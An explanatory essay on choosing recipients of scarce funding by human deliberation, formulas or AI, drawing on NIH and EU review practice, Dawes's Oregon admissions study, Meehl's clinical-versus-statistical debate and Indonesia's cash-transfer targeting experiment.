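# Combining human deliberation with algorithms and AI in deciding who gets scarce funding

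## Funding decisions and what makes their parameters well defined

A funding decision divides a limited sum among applicants who together ask for more than is available. Research councils, charities, universities and welfare offices all make such decisions, and applicants' chances are often low. The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme (MSCA), which pays for postdoctoral fellowships, received 17,066 applications in its 2025 round. According to the European Commission's *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026), 1,610 were funded, or 9.6% of the 16,836 eligible applications.

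Funders can choose by deliberation or with a decision aid, and many combine the two. In deliberation, people discuss the cases and reach a joint judgement, which is different from averaging scores that each person gave alone. A decision aid is a formula, statistical model or AI system whose output informs or makes the decision. For example, a large language model (LLM) can read an application and return a score or comments. Some decision aids need no computer. A clerk who adds up points from a fixed table is following a mechanical rule, a procedure that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Which approach suits a given call depends a good deal on how precisely the funder can define what it is choosing.

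### The stages of a call

In a hypothetical call, 100 applications compete for 10 grants of equal size. Staff first check eligibility (right country, budget under the ceiling, form in on time), and four applications fail. Next comes triage, which removes some applications or sends them down a different route before full review. Here it removes 46, leaving 50. Three reviewers separately score each of these. A panel then discusses the 25 with the best scores and revises some of those scores. In the final allocation, someone with authority over the budget considers the panel's ranking, the money available and whatever else the funder cares about, and approves ten grants.

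Real funders arrange these stages differently. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, triage comes after reviewers score applications separately. NIH's *Preliminary Score Matrix* explains that the official running the panel uses these preliminary scores to pick out applications that the panel may leave undiscussed. Panels usually discuss about half of the applications they receive. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) cut that to 30–35% for the round ending in January 2027 because more than 35,000 applications had already come in. Applications in the middle third are labeled "competitive but not discussed" and can still win funding, so triage at NIH partly decides which applications panels deliberate on.

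Even the panel's discussion ends in a mechanical rule. Each member privately gives a whole number from 1 (best) to 9, and staff average the numbers and multiply by ten, so an average of 1.3 becomes a score of 13.

Funders have mostly used decision aids for peripheral tasks in this process. In *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook written with 13 research funders, Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) listed tasks such as checking eligibility, matching reviewers to proposals, spotting similar proposals and checking the quality of reviewers' feedback. They suggested that AI use might still be legitimate only for administrative work, not for judging a project's content. Some funders, including Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation, already use AI in judging content.

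### Facts, forecasts and values

A single funding decision contains questions of quite different kinds, and a decision aid has a different job in each.

Some questions are about facts, such as whether the applicant finished a doctorate within the last eight years. The answer exists on the day of the decision, and anyone who opens the file can check it. The decision aid has to find the answer and apply the funder's rule to it. Problems tend to come from the rule. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes how programmers turning a vague policy into code end up settling the vague parts themselves, and so make policy without any authority to do so.

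Other questions are forecasts. Will this project produce results? Will this family lose its home? Nobody can look up the answer, so the decision aid estimates a probability from past cases, and one can judge its accuracy only later and over many cases. There is a further complication, which Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrated with an umbrella and a rain dance. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Write Y for the outcome, X₀ for the decision and π for the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff is then

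dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The size of the term ∂π/∂X₀ depends on Y, so computing it requires a forecast of Y. Computing the product after the plus sign requires an estimate of how much the decision changes Y. This product is zero for umbrellas because they do not change the weather.

Most grants are closer to the rain dance than to the umbrella, because their value depends on what the money changes. A forecast of success can favour applicants who would have succeeded without the grant, and funding them achieves little. Kleinberg and colleagues' example, hip and knee replacement, is closer to the umbrella. The operation is only worth having for patients who live long enough to benefit, so the decision depends mostly on predicting who will die within the year. Even there, they had to check whether the patients at highest risk also had the most to gain, and they found no sign of it.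 A funder that picks grantees by forecast should likewise check whether the applicants it would reject have the most to gain.

The remaining questions are about values, such as how much better an established laboratory's proposal must be to beat a newcomer's. Data cannot settle them. A decision aid can apply weights and show the results, but people have to choose the weights. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), retells a case from Denver that shows how to separate values from facts. In 1974 the police wanted a new type of bullet, and the two sides argued over particular bullets, with politicians judging ballistics and ballistics experts judging policy. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers only what mattered to them, which was stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders.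 Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the points equally and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and injured them less. The city council accepted it. Denver was lucky that all but eight bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet, which made the choice of weights matter less than it seemed to.

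NIH has been moving the other way, at least for final allocation. About half of its institutes used to set a payline, a score cut-off within which they funded most applications. NIH (2025) replaced paylines with six principles, including scientific merit, career stage and geographic balance. It stated no weights for them and left the decision to each institute's director. Thirteen directors defended the change in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026), saying that it wrote into policy what many institutes already did, while granting that applicants may find it harder to judge their chances. In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop releasing the overall score even to its own directors, who would instead see "Most Competitive", "Competitive" or "Not Discussed". *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) described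 these categories as large enough to avoid creating artificial paylines. The directors have a point, since a strict cut-off gives career stage and geography a weight of zero. But outsiders cannot work out what weights a director privately gave the six principles.

### Four tests

The parameters of a funding decision are well defined when it passes four tests:

1. The funder has stated its target, the thing it wants to select for, and someone can measure it.
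2. The inputs mean the same thing for every applicant.
3. The people responsible agreed the weights and limits before they saw the cases.
4. There are past cases with known outcomes.

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit passes all four tests. It offers people at risk of losing their homes a few months of help from a case manager and an average of $6,469 in financial assistance. The target is homelessness within the next 18 months, according to the local news outlet LAist. The inputs are county records such as emergency room visits, psychiatric admissions and arrests. People don't apply, so no one can gain by writing a better application. A statistical model fixes the weights before anyone is considered, and the programme caps what each household can receive. California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* reports a test of the model on 47,582 people from 2019, with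 18 months of later records for each.

Passing the tests does not show that the funding prevents homelessness. The model predicts who is at risk, but the county also wants to know whom the help would keep from becoming homeless. A randomised trial should answer that in 2027. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) compares 335 people who enrolled in the pilot with 1,285 whom staff tried to reach but who did not enroll. After adjustment for differences between the groups, 1.8% of those enrolled later used shelters or street outreach, against 6.2% of the others. For recorded homelessness of any kind, which is what the model predicts, the figures were 26.6% and 30.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

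Elsewhere in the United States, housing authorities often allocate assistance without a stated target. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found authorities ranking veterans above households with heavy rent burdens. The authorities may have intended this, but they rarely recorded their reasons, so no one can tell whether the rule is working. A stated target can also be the wrong one. The same chapter describes how Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a health system that used the cost of patients' care to decide who needed extra help. Black patients' care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, so the algorithm understated their need.

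The inputs were not comparable in another of the chapter's examples, a state programme that pays for caregivers. The assessment form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for an amputee. The same entry on another person's form meant that their feet were healthy.

NIH's review panels do not use weights agreed beforehand. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, guidance from NIH's institute for infectious diseases (NIAID), tells applicants that the overall score is not a sum or average of the scores on separate criteria, and that reviewers weigh the criteria "as they see fit". NIH's newer *Reviewer Guide* narrows this discretion a little by making the importance of the research the "primary driver" of the score, but it does not specify how much more importance should count than the other criteria.

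Funding calls that seek benefits to society from research lack the past cases needed to make their parameters well defined. Newman-Griffis and colleagues point out that such benefits usually come from many projects together and spread through informal contacts and researchers' later careers, so no one can trace them to a particular grant. They add that a model trained on a funder's old portfolio will probably do badly with radically new ideas, which many funders most want to support.

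### Counting errors

If the funder in the imaginary call picked six of the ten applications that later proved best under its stated target, it made four false rejections and four false acceptances. A false rejection is turning down an application that the funder should have funded under its target, and a false acceptance is funding one that it should have turned down.

The error rate depends on the denominator. Four false rejections are 40% of the ten best applications but only 4.4% of the 90 rejections, so anyone selling the system has an incentive to report the second figure. Triage errors are especially easy to understate this way. If one of the 46 applications that triage removed was among the ten best, 98% of the removals were correct, but the funder lost a tenth of the best applications before full review began.

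A model's error rates mean little until they are compared with how the alternative would have done. In Los Angeles, the model's list missed 61% of the men and 62% of the women who went on to become homeless, and only about one in four of the people on it were likely to lose their homes. But people on the list became homeless at nearly 3.5 times the rate of the eligible population.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same applications agree, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The usual version takes the difference d between each application's two ranks and computes 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of applications. If one reviewer ranks five applications 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Dawes thought correlation was the natural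 measure for selection, since a school with more applicants than places wants the best ones and a good ordering identifies them. This reasoning is right but incomplete, because a funder cares most about the order near the cut-off, and a correlation over the whole list can hide differences there. With one grant to give, these two reviewers would choose different winners. If the second reviewer's ranks had been 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, they would have chosen the same winner, and the correlation would still be 0.8.

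Agreement between raters needs similar care, because some of it arises by chance. If two reviewers each recommend 10 of the 100 applications and four appear on both lists, they agree on 88 applications, the four both would fund and the 84 both would reject. Two people who each picked ten applications at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (88 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.33.

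### Agreeing with reviewers and being right

A developer can train a model to copy what past reviewers decided or to predict what later happened to the applicants. The resulting models may look alike, but they need different evidence. Suppose the reviewers in the imaginary call chose six of the ten best applications, and a model's ten choices include seven of theirs. The model could have chosen as many as nine of the best applications or as few as three. If it had made all the same choices as the reviewers, it would have chosen exactly six and repeated their four mistakes.

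Copying human judgements does have the merit of removing inconsistency. In one study that Dawes summarised, 29 clinical psychologists judged from test profiles whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. Their judgements correlated 0.28 on average with the later diagnoses. Models that imitated the psychologists reached 0.31, and a model fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46 on fresh cases. Imitation removed some of the noise in the psychologists' judgements but kept their systematic errors. A model can also agree with human judges for bad reasons. Good writers tend to use long words, so an essay-grading program that rewards them will often agree with human graders without checking whether the argument is coherent.

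When nobody can measure the outcome of a funding decision, reviewers' judgement may be the only standard for evaluating a decision aid. Agreement with the reviewers then shows that the aid could replace one of them, but it does not show how good their judgement was.

### What a mistake costs

With a fixed budget, every award displaces another. Moving an application up to tenth place in the imaginary call pushes a different one down to eleventh, so a false acceptance loses both the grant and whatever the displaced applicant would have done with it. The EU fellowships put 261 projects on a reserve list in case more money became available. Some of the other unfunded applicants get a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, which the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* describes as recognition for high-quality proposals that the budget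 could not cover. Applications rose by 64.6% in one year, according to UKRO's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,058 proposals*.

Funders also learn from final reports when a project they funded has failed, but they usually don't find out when a project they rejected would have succeeded. Even the successes are misleading evidence of good selection, because the award itself helps people succeed. Dawes made this point about admissions officers, who feel vindicated when a student they picked does well, though much of the credit may belong to the programme.

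The Los Angeles unit cannot serve everyone on its high-risk list, so staff choose at random whom to contact (California Policy Lab, 2024). The people they do not contact still appear in county records, and the trial will compare the two groups. A research funder that ranks its applications and funds the top ten has no such comparison group.

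## Graduate admissions: a simple formula against a committee

A graduate department, like a research funder, never learns how the applicants it turned away would have done. But it watches the people it admits for several years, so someone can later compare the admissions committee's judgments of them with how they turned out. Robyn Dawes did this for the University of Oregon's psychology department in a 1971 paper.

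### The Oregon study

Dawes started with 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated the students they felt comfortable rating, from 5 (outstanding) down to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). The average student received between five and six ratings. The ratings were subjective, but Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that they mattered because the faculty's impressions largely determined what job a student got afterwards.

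Dawes's formula used three numbers from the application file: the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, a standardised test), the undergraduate grade average, and a rating from 1 to 6 of how selective the applicant's college was. He chose the weights by multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum that correlates best with the outcome. Such weights tend to predict better for the students used to choose them than for anyone else, so he fitted them on half of the sample and tested them on other students. He also tried putting the three numbers on a common scale and adding them with equal weights.

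| What predicted the later faculty ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Committee members' average rating | 0.19 |
| Undergraduate grades alone | 0.21 |
| A linear model imitating the committee | 0.25 |
| Three numbers, fitted weights | 0.38 |
| Three numbers, equal weights | 0.48 |

The figure for grades comes from Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), which summarizes the 1971 paper and gives a slightly higher figure for the fitted formula, 0.40. The committee came last even though it had more information than the formula, including transcripts and letters of recommendation.

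The comparison is weaker than the table suggests, though. The committee's rating scale changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the 0.19. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes every other figure in the table. On these numbers alone, the committee might have been as good as the formula. The 0.19 also describes an average of the members' ratings, not the result of deliberation, and nobody measured whether discussing the cases made the committee's judgement better or worse.

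Dawes's other result, on triage, is arguably more useful to a funder with a large pile of applications. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that a cut-off on the formula's score could have removed 55% of the applicants whom the committee considered and then rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. This would have saved the committee a lot of reading, although the result measures the formula's agreement with the committee, not its accuracy.

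A cut-off that works perfectly on old cases may fail on new ones, so Dawes tested it the following year. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he also included any below it who seemed to him to have strengths that grades and test scores missed. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with some special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength.

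Lewis Goldberg later gave prospective applicants a revised formula, the average GRE score plus 100 times the grade average. He advised anyone scoring below 950 (for example, a GRE average of 600 and a grade average of 3.5 give exactly 950) not to apply, and published the chances of admission for higher scores. Some people called this dehumanising, but it at least let applicants judge their chances before they paid the $25 fee.

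Dawes met more resistance when he proposed a formula for allocating money. In 1970 he suggested that Oregon's fellowship committee use a point system, with explicit measures of merit and need, to divide cuts in federal fellowships among departments. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

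### Meehl's question

The Oregon study was part of a debate that Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, started in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked which way of combining information about a person gives better predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, defines the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. Because the comparison is only about how information is combined, a formula can include an interviewer's impression of a candidate, entered as a number.

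Meehl set two main rules for a fair comparison between a person and a formula. Both should have the same information, and the formula should get no credit for accuracy that came from fitting its weights to chance patterns in one sample. He found roughly 20 studies, and in all of them the formula did as well as the person or better.

A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical prediction was substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they were about equal. In a later preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the clinicians' share at no more than 5%, which is below the meta-analysis's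 range and favours his own argument. An organisation that replaces judgement with a formula can expect a modest gain or a tie much more often than a loss, and a tie favours the formula because it is cheaper.

Experts can still supply the judgments that a formula combines. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists rated biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, on nine features and on overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same pathologists' ratings of the nine features did predict survival, modestly. The pathologists knew what to look for and could see it on the slide, but they lost information when they combined the features in their heads. In a funding call, the equivalent would be to have reviewers score an application's features separately and then combine the scores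 with a formula.

### Where a judge's accuracy comes from

A reviewer can misjudge applicants by giving the evidence the wrong weights, or by applying sensible weights differently from one day to the next. The lens model equation, which grew out of work by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates these two problems.

Suppose a reviewer scores many applications on a few cues, such as publications and budget, and the outcomes later become known. Fit one linear formula that predicts the outcomes from the cues, and another that predicts the reviewer's scores from the same cues. The reviewer's accuracy r, the correlation between scores and outcomes, is then

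r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

- Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It measures the reviewer's knowledge, meaning how closely the reviewer's weights resemble the best ones.
- Rₛ is how closely the reviewer's actual scores follow the formula fitted to them. It mostly measures consistency.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the reviewer picks up something valid that a linear formula on these cues misses.

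Replacing the reviewer with the formula fitted to the reviewer's scores sets Rₛ to 1, so the term containing C disappears and the accuracy becomes G·Rₑ. The formula is more consistent than the reviewer but leaves out whatever the reviewer knew beyond the cues.

For example, a reviewer might have G = 0.9 and Rₛ = 0.8 and judge outcomes for which Rₑ = 0.6. The model of this reviewer has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the reviewer's departures from the model are just noise, C is 0 and the reviewer's own accuracy is 0.43, well below the model's. If the reviewer also knows which laboratories are about to lose their best people, and C is 0.4, the reviewer's accuracy rises to 0.43 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.62, which is better than the model and slightly better than the best linear formula. The reviewer and the model are equally accurate when C = 0.225. For a more consistent reviewer, with Rₛ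 = 0.95, this threshold drops to about 0.11, because there is less noise for the model to remove.

Dawes and colleagues say that studies consistently find C to be negligible, with only the linear part of people's judgements related to the outcomes. Even so, Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analysed 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found that people's judgements were fairly accurate on average.

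Models of judges usually beat the judges. When 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 other students, the model of each judge was more accurate than the judge, and average accuracy was 0.33 for the judges and 0.50 for their models. The one published exception Dawes knew of in 1979 came from Robert Libby, who asked 43 loan officers to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74% right on average and their models 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, and 72% of the models beat their officers. A simple ratio of assets to liabilities got 80% right. The models seem to have done poorly in Libby's study more because of how he had entered the ratios than because of anything special the officers knew.

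In 1971 Dawes thought that such models work because they keep a judge's sound principles and drop the noise from headaches, boredom or an unusually strong run of applications. A year later he wrote "I was wrong". In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) asked a research assistant to build 10,000 linear models for each of several prediction problems. The weights were random, except that each cue had to count in the right direction. On average these models did about as well as the models of the experts, or better. In Oregon the random models averaged 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the model of the committee.

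This is more damaging to the committee than its inconsistency. A model of the committee is consistent, so its low accuracy must come from the weights, and random weights would typically have done better. This also weakens a popular argument for training a machine to imitate reviewers, that the machine distils their expertise. People may be able to get some of the gain from imitation by choosing the right cues and adding them up.

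### Why equal weights work, and when they don't

The accuracy of any weighted sum of the cues equals Rₑ times its correlation with the best weighted sum. That correlation is usually high even when the weights are wrong, so using the wrong weights reduces accuracy only a little.

Suppose the best formula uses two cues on a common scale and counts one twice as much as the other. If the cues are uncorrelated, an equally weighted sum correlates 0.95 with the best sum and so keeps 95% of its accuracy. If the cues correlate 0.5 with each other, as grades and test scores might, the equally weighted sum keeps 98%.

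Fitted weights have errors of their own because they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimated that they need 15 to 20 past cases per cue to do better than equal weights on new cases, and his examples fit this fairly well. The Illinois study had 90 students and ten cues, and equal weights reached 0.60 against 0.57 for fitted weights. The study of psychiatric diagnoses had 861 patients and 11 test scores, and fitted weights reached 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. A small funder with 60 past grants and eight criteria has fewer than eight cases per criterion, which is closer to the Illinois study.

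Donald Rubin looked at how 82 law schools could combine grades and admission test scores over three years. He calculated weights for each school and then moved them part of the way towards the average for all schools. These adjusted weights generally predicted new students' performance better than either the school's own weights from the previous year or the average weights. Funders with similar programmes could pool their records in the same way.

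Equal weighting fails when its assumptions fail, and some of the failures are severe:

- One cue may matter far more than the rest. If the best weights are 10 to 1, equal weights on two uncorrelated cues keep only 77% of the accuracy. Adding every criterion that someone on the board likes has this effect, since the useless ones dilute the useful ones.
- A cue may count in the wrong direction. In the example with weights of 2 to 1, reversing the less important cue cuts the retained accuracy to 32%.
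- The cues may trade off against each other. With a correlation of −0.5 between them, equal weights keep 87% in that example. This is likely after triage, when the surviving applications with weak track records are there because their ideas are strong.
- More of something may be good only up to a point. A budget can be too small or too large for the work, so someone has to convert it into a rating of how suitable it is before adding it to anything.

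Dawes recommended equal weights even for outcomes that nobody can measure in time, such as a student's professional fulfilment 20 years later. Nobody can fit weights to an outcome that hasn't happened yet, but people can still choose the cues and judge whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome. This is reasonable, but without outcome data nobody can discover that they got a cue's direction wrong.

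### Broken legs and other objections

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the equation. No list of cues includes everything that might matter, and a person can recognise a decisive fact the first time it comes up. This is an argument for letting people override the formula.

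People override formulas too often because they treat too many cases as exceptions. Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked people to pick the winners of a baseball award from lists of candidates, and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers. People with high and low knowledge of baseball both averaged fewer than 14, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. Goldberg had found the same pattern when he gave clinicians a rule for diagnosing psychiatric patients. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had run such tests in only a few contexts.

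In some cases the extra information was also real. In one intensive care study, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a standard severity score did. The specialist had more information than the score used, which breaks Meehl's first rule, so the result doesn't show that people combine information better. But that distinction may not matter to a funder. If reviewers have information that the formula lacks, removing them loses that information, at least until somebody adds it to the formula. More or less that happened in intensive care, where an improved scoring system later outperformed such judgements.

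Dawes also replied that, in admissions and grants, choosing someone with a low score because of a special talent means rejecting someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Changing the forecast for one professor because of a broken leg takes nothing from anyone else. An override in a funding call moves money between applicants, so it is fair only if the person making it has looked for the same merit in the applicants who would lose out.

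A more technical objection is that Dawes had outcomes only for students the committee had admitted. This probably makes the committee look worse than it was. Its members had already used their ratings to reject the weak applicants, so the remaining ratings would all have been fairly high, with little variation to correlate with outcomes. If the ratings of admitted students were spread half as widely as those of all applicants, a standard correction would raise the committee's correlation from 0.19 to about 0.36. The formula's correlation would rise too, though perhaps by less, since the committee did not select on the formula directly. Nobody can calculate the true gap between the two from the Oregon data.

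This objection weakens the general finding less than it weakens the Oregon result. Einhorn knew how long all of his patients lived, and Libby knew what happened to all 60 firms. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania, the board released 85% of the prisoners it decided on, so selection had removed relatively few. The interviewers' ratings had almost no correlation with how parolees behaved over the next year (0.06 at most), while a formula using three background facts correlated at 0.22.

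Correlations of 0.22 and 0.38 are both low, but the difference between them matters. If a school takes the top tenth of its applicants and scores follow a bell curve, a method with a correlation of 0.2 admits students who average 0.35 standard deviations above the typical applicant, and a method with 0.4 admits students who average 0.70 above. One dean underestimated this gain, telling Dawes that the formula's 0.4 was no great improvement on the committee's 0.2 because "twice nothing is nothing". Even so, most of what happens to people in their twenties is unpredictable at the time of admission, however confident the committee is.

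The most serious objection for funders is that these studies use outcomes that are easy to measure, such as grades and diagnoses. Dawes replied that there was no reason to expect people to do better on important long-term outcomes. He argued that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that critics had had 25 years to produce an example in which human judgement held up better than a formula. This answers the objection well if the long-term outcome is a later version of the short-term one, but less well if the committee was looking for something else entirely. A committee that wanted a few highly original researchers, and accepted that some of its choices would fail, could score poorly on average faculty ratings and still achieve its aim.

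Dawes and colleagues would tell such a committee to record its hunches as numbers, add them to the formula and test whether they predict anything. The committee would have to define originality first, then wait long enough to observe it.

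## Cash transfers in Indonesia and Togo: a formula, a village meeting, or both

A government that gives cash to poor households can find out whether it chose well much sooner than a university can. Surveyors visit a sample of homes, add up what each household eats and buys, and compare the totals with the list of recipients. Poorer countries usually judge need by consumption per person, since many people there farm or work informally and have no payslip. But an interview can take three hours, so governments need a quicker way to choose among millions of households.

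Cash transfer programmes commonly choose recipients by a proxy means test or by community targeting. A proxy means test is a formula that predicts a household's consumption from things a visitor can see or check, such as the roof, the television and the number of children. In community targeting, neighbours choose the recipients, usually at a meeting. The formula will probably miss a family in a good house whose earner has just fallen ill. Neighbours may know about the illness, but they may also favour the village head's relatives.

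### The Indonesian experiment

In 2005 Indonesia began paying about $10 a month to 19.2 million households. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to households that were not poor, while 47% of poor households got nothing. People protested over the lists of recipients, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues then ran an experiment with the government in 640 small communities, averaging 54 households each, in three provinces (*Targeting the Poor*, 2010). They randomly assigned each community to one of three methods of choosing recipients.

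In 209 villages, surveyors recorded 49 facts about every household, covering the building, its contents, and the family's schooling and work. The government had already used older surveys to estimate a formula for each district that predicted consumption from these facts. On average, the formulas explained 48% of the variation in consumption. The households with the lowest predicted consumption got the money.

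In 214 villages, residents held a meeting to rank all households. A facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end for the poorest and the other for the most well-off. He showed the residents two cards with the names of households, asked which household was better off, and put both cards on the string. He then asked where a third card belonged, and so on through the shuffled pile. On average 45% of households attended, and the ranking took an hour and 40 minutes.

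The other 217 villages used a hybrid. They held the same meeting, but the facilitator announced that surveyors would check the households at the bottom of the ranking. The surveyors visited one and a half times as many households as there were payments, and the formula determined which of these households received one.

The number of payments in each village was fixed in advance and covered about 30% of households. Each payment was $3, a little more than a day's wage. Beforehand, an independent survey firm had measured the consumption of a sample of 5,756 households. Excluding a household below a poverty line of about $2 per person per day (adjusted for local prices) counted as an error, as did paying one above it.

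| Errors among households that were | Formula | Meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor (under about $1) | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Near poor (about $1 to $2) | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Just above the line | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| Better off | 13% | 16% | 15% |
| All households | 30% | 33% | 33% |

The formula made about a tenth fewer errors overall than the meeting, but the difference is only marginally significant. Most of the gap came from households near the poverty line, and only the differences just above that line are clearly larger than chance. Among the very poor, the meeting did as well as the formula. The recipients' average consumption was much the same under all three methods, so the meeting's extra errors did little harm. J-PAL, a research centre at MIT, reports in its summary *Effectively Targeting Anti-Poverty Programs in Indonesia* that the researchers expected the formula and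 the meeting to reduce poverty by similar amounts in a national programme. All three methods missed about half of the poor, though some of these apparent errors come from the difficulty of measuring consumption.

A formula can compare households in different villages, while a meeting can only rank those in its own. Because the number of payments in each village was fixed, the formula could not use such comparisons to move payments between villages. Alatas and colleagues calculated that doing so would have cut the formula's error rate by another three percentage points.

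Villagers preferred the meeting by a wide margin. Among village heads, 94% thought the meeting was an appropriate method, compared with 76% for the hybrid and 57% for the formula. Complaint boxes collected an average of 0.6 complaints in meeting villages and 1.7 in formula villages.

Taking part in the meetings does not seem to explain this. About half of the villages that held meetings were randomly assigned to admit only a few people, picked by the village head, and satisfaction there was just as high. Satisfaction also did not depend on how closely the village's list matched the formula's. Alatas and colleagues suspect that people were satisfied because they knew some local process had taken place. If so, satisfaction with a process is weak evidence of whether the discussion improved the choices.

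The restricted meetings also tested for elite capture, in which local leaders steer aid to their friends and relatives. Errors were no more common when the leaders met alone. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to be paid when a meeting decided than when the formula did. However, the payment was only $3, so leaders had little to gain by cheating.

Tiredness may have been a bigger problem. Ranking 75 households takes at least 363 comparisons. In villages that used only the meeting, the error rate was about six percentage points higher for the last household ranked than for the first, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

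### Two ideas of poverty

The villagers may have been worse at identifying households with low consumption because they didn't know how much their neighbours consumed, or because they were ranking households by something else. Alatas and colleagues think it was mostly the second reason.

Before the experiment, surveyors asked people in each village to rank some of their neighbours privately and to place themselves on a ladder from poorest to richest. The formula's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.45 with consumption, compared with 0.39 for the meeting's. The meeting's ranking matched the neighbours' private rankings more closely (0.75 against 0.51), but this comparison is partly circular because people from the same village produced both. People's ratings of themselves are better evidence, and the meeting's ranking matched those more closely too (0.45 against 0.34).

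The villagers also knew a good deal about consumption. Their private rankings were related to it even among households with the same formula score. But they considered other things too. Among households with the same consumption per person, villagers at the meetings ranked widows as poorer. They ranked large households as richer, presumably because people who live together share costs. They also ranked families with ties to local leaders as richer, perhaps because those families can get help in a bad month. Alatas and colleagues could not completely rule out that the villagers lacked some of the information in the formula.

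An imaginary village shows how much the definition can matter. It has six households, money for two payments and, for simplicity, a formula that predicts consumption perfectly.

| Household | Consumption per person per day | Villagers' ranking (1 = poorest) |
|---|---|---|
| A: family of eight sharing a house | $1.60 | 3 |
| B: young couple with well-off relatives | $1.70 | 4 |
| C: widow living alone | $1.80 | 1 |
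| D: labourer recovering from an illness | $1.90 | 2 |
| E: shopkeeper's family | $3.50 | 5 |
| F: teacher's family | $5.00 | 6 |

The formula pays A and B, which is the correct list if poverty means low consumption. By the villagers' own definition of poverty, the list is as bad as it could be, with four of the six households classified wrongly, because it leaves out both of the households they consider poorest. The meeting pays C and D, which makes no errors by the villagers' definition and four by consumption. Yet the two orderings have a rank correlation of 0.54, and the average consumption of the two sets of recipients differs by only 20 cents.

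Under the hybrid, the villagers shortlist households C, D and A, and the formula then selects the two that consume least, A and C. Judged by consumption, the hybrid wrongly pays C and leaves out B, while judged by the villagers' ranking, it wrongly pays A and leaves out D. With two errors on either measure, it is worse than the formula at finding the households that consume least and worse than the meeting at following the villagers' ranking.

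Indonesia's formula passed all four tests for well-defined parameters, but that does not make consumption the right target. A government that wants to put widows ahead of other households with the same consumption can write that into its formula. But if it lets villagers decide what poverty means, it shouldn't count every departure from consumption as a mistake.

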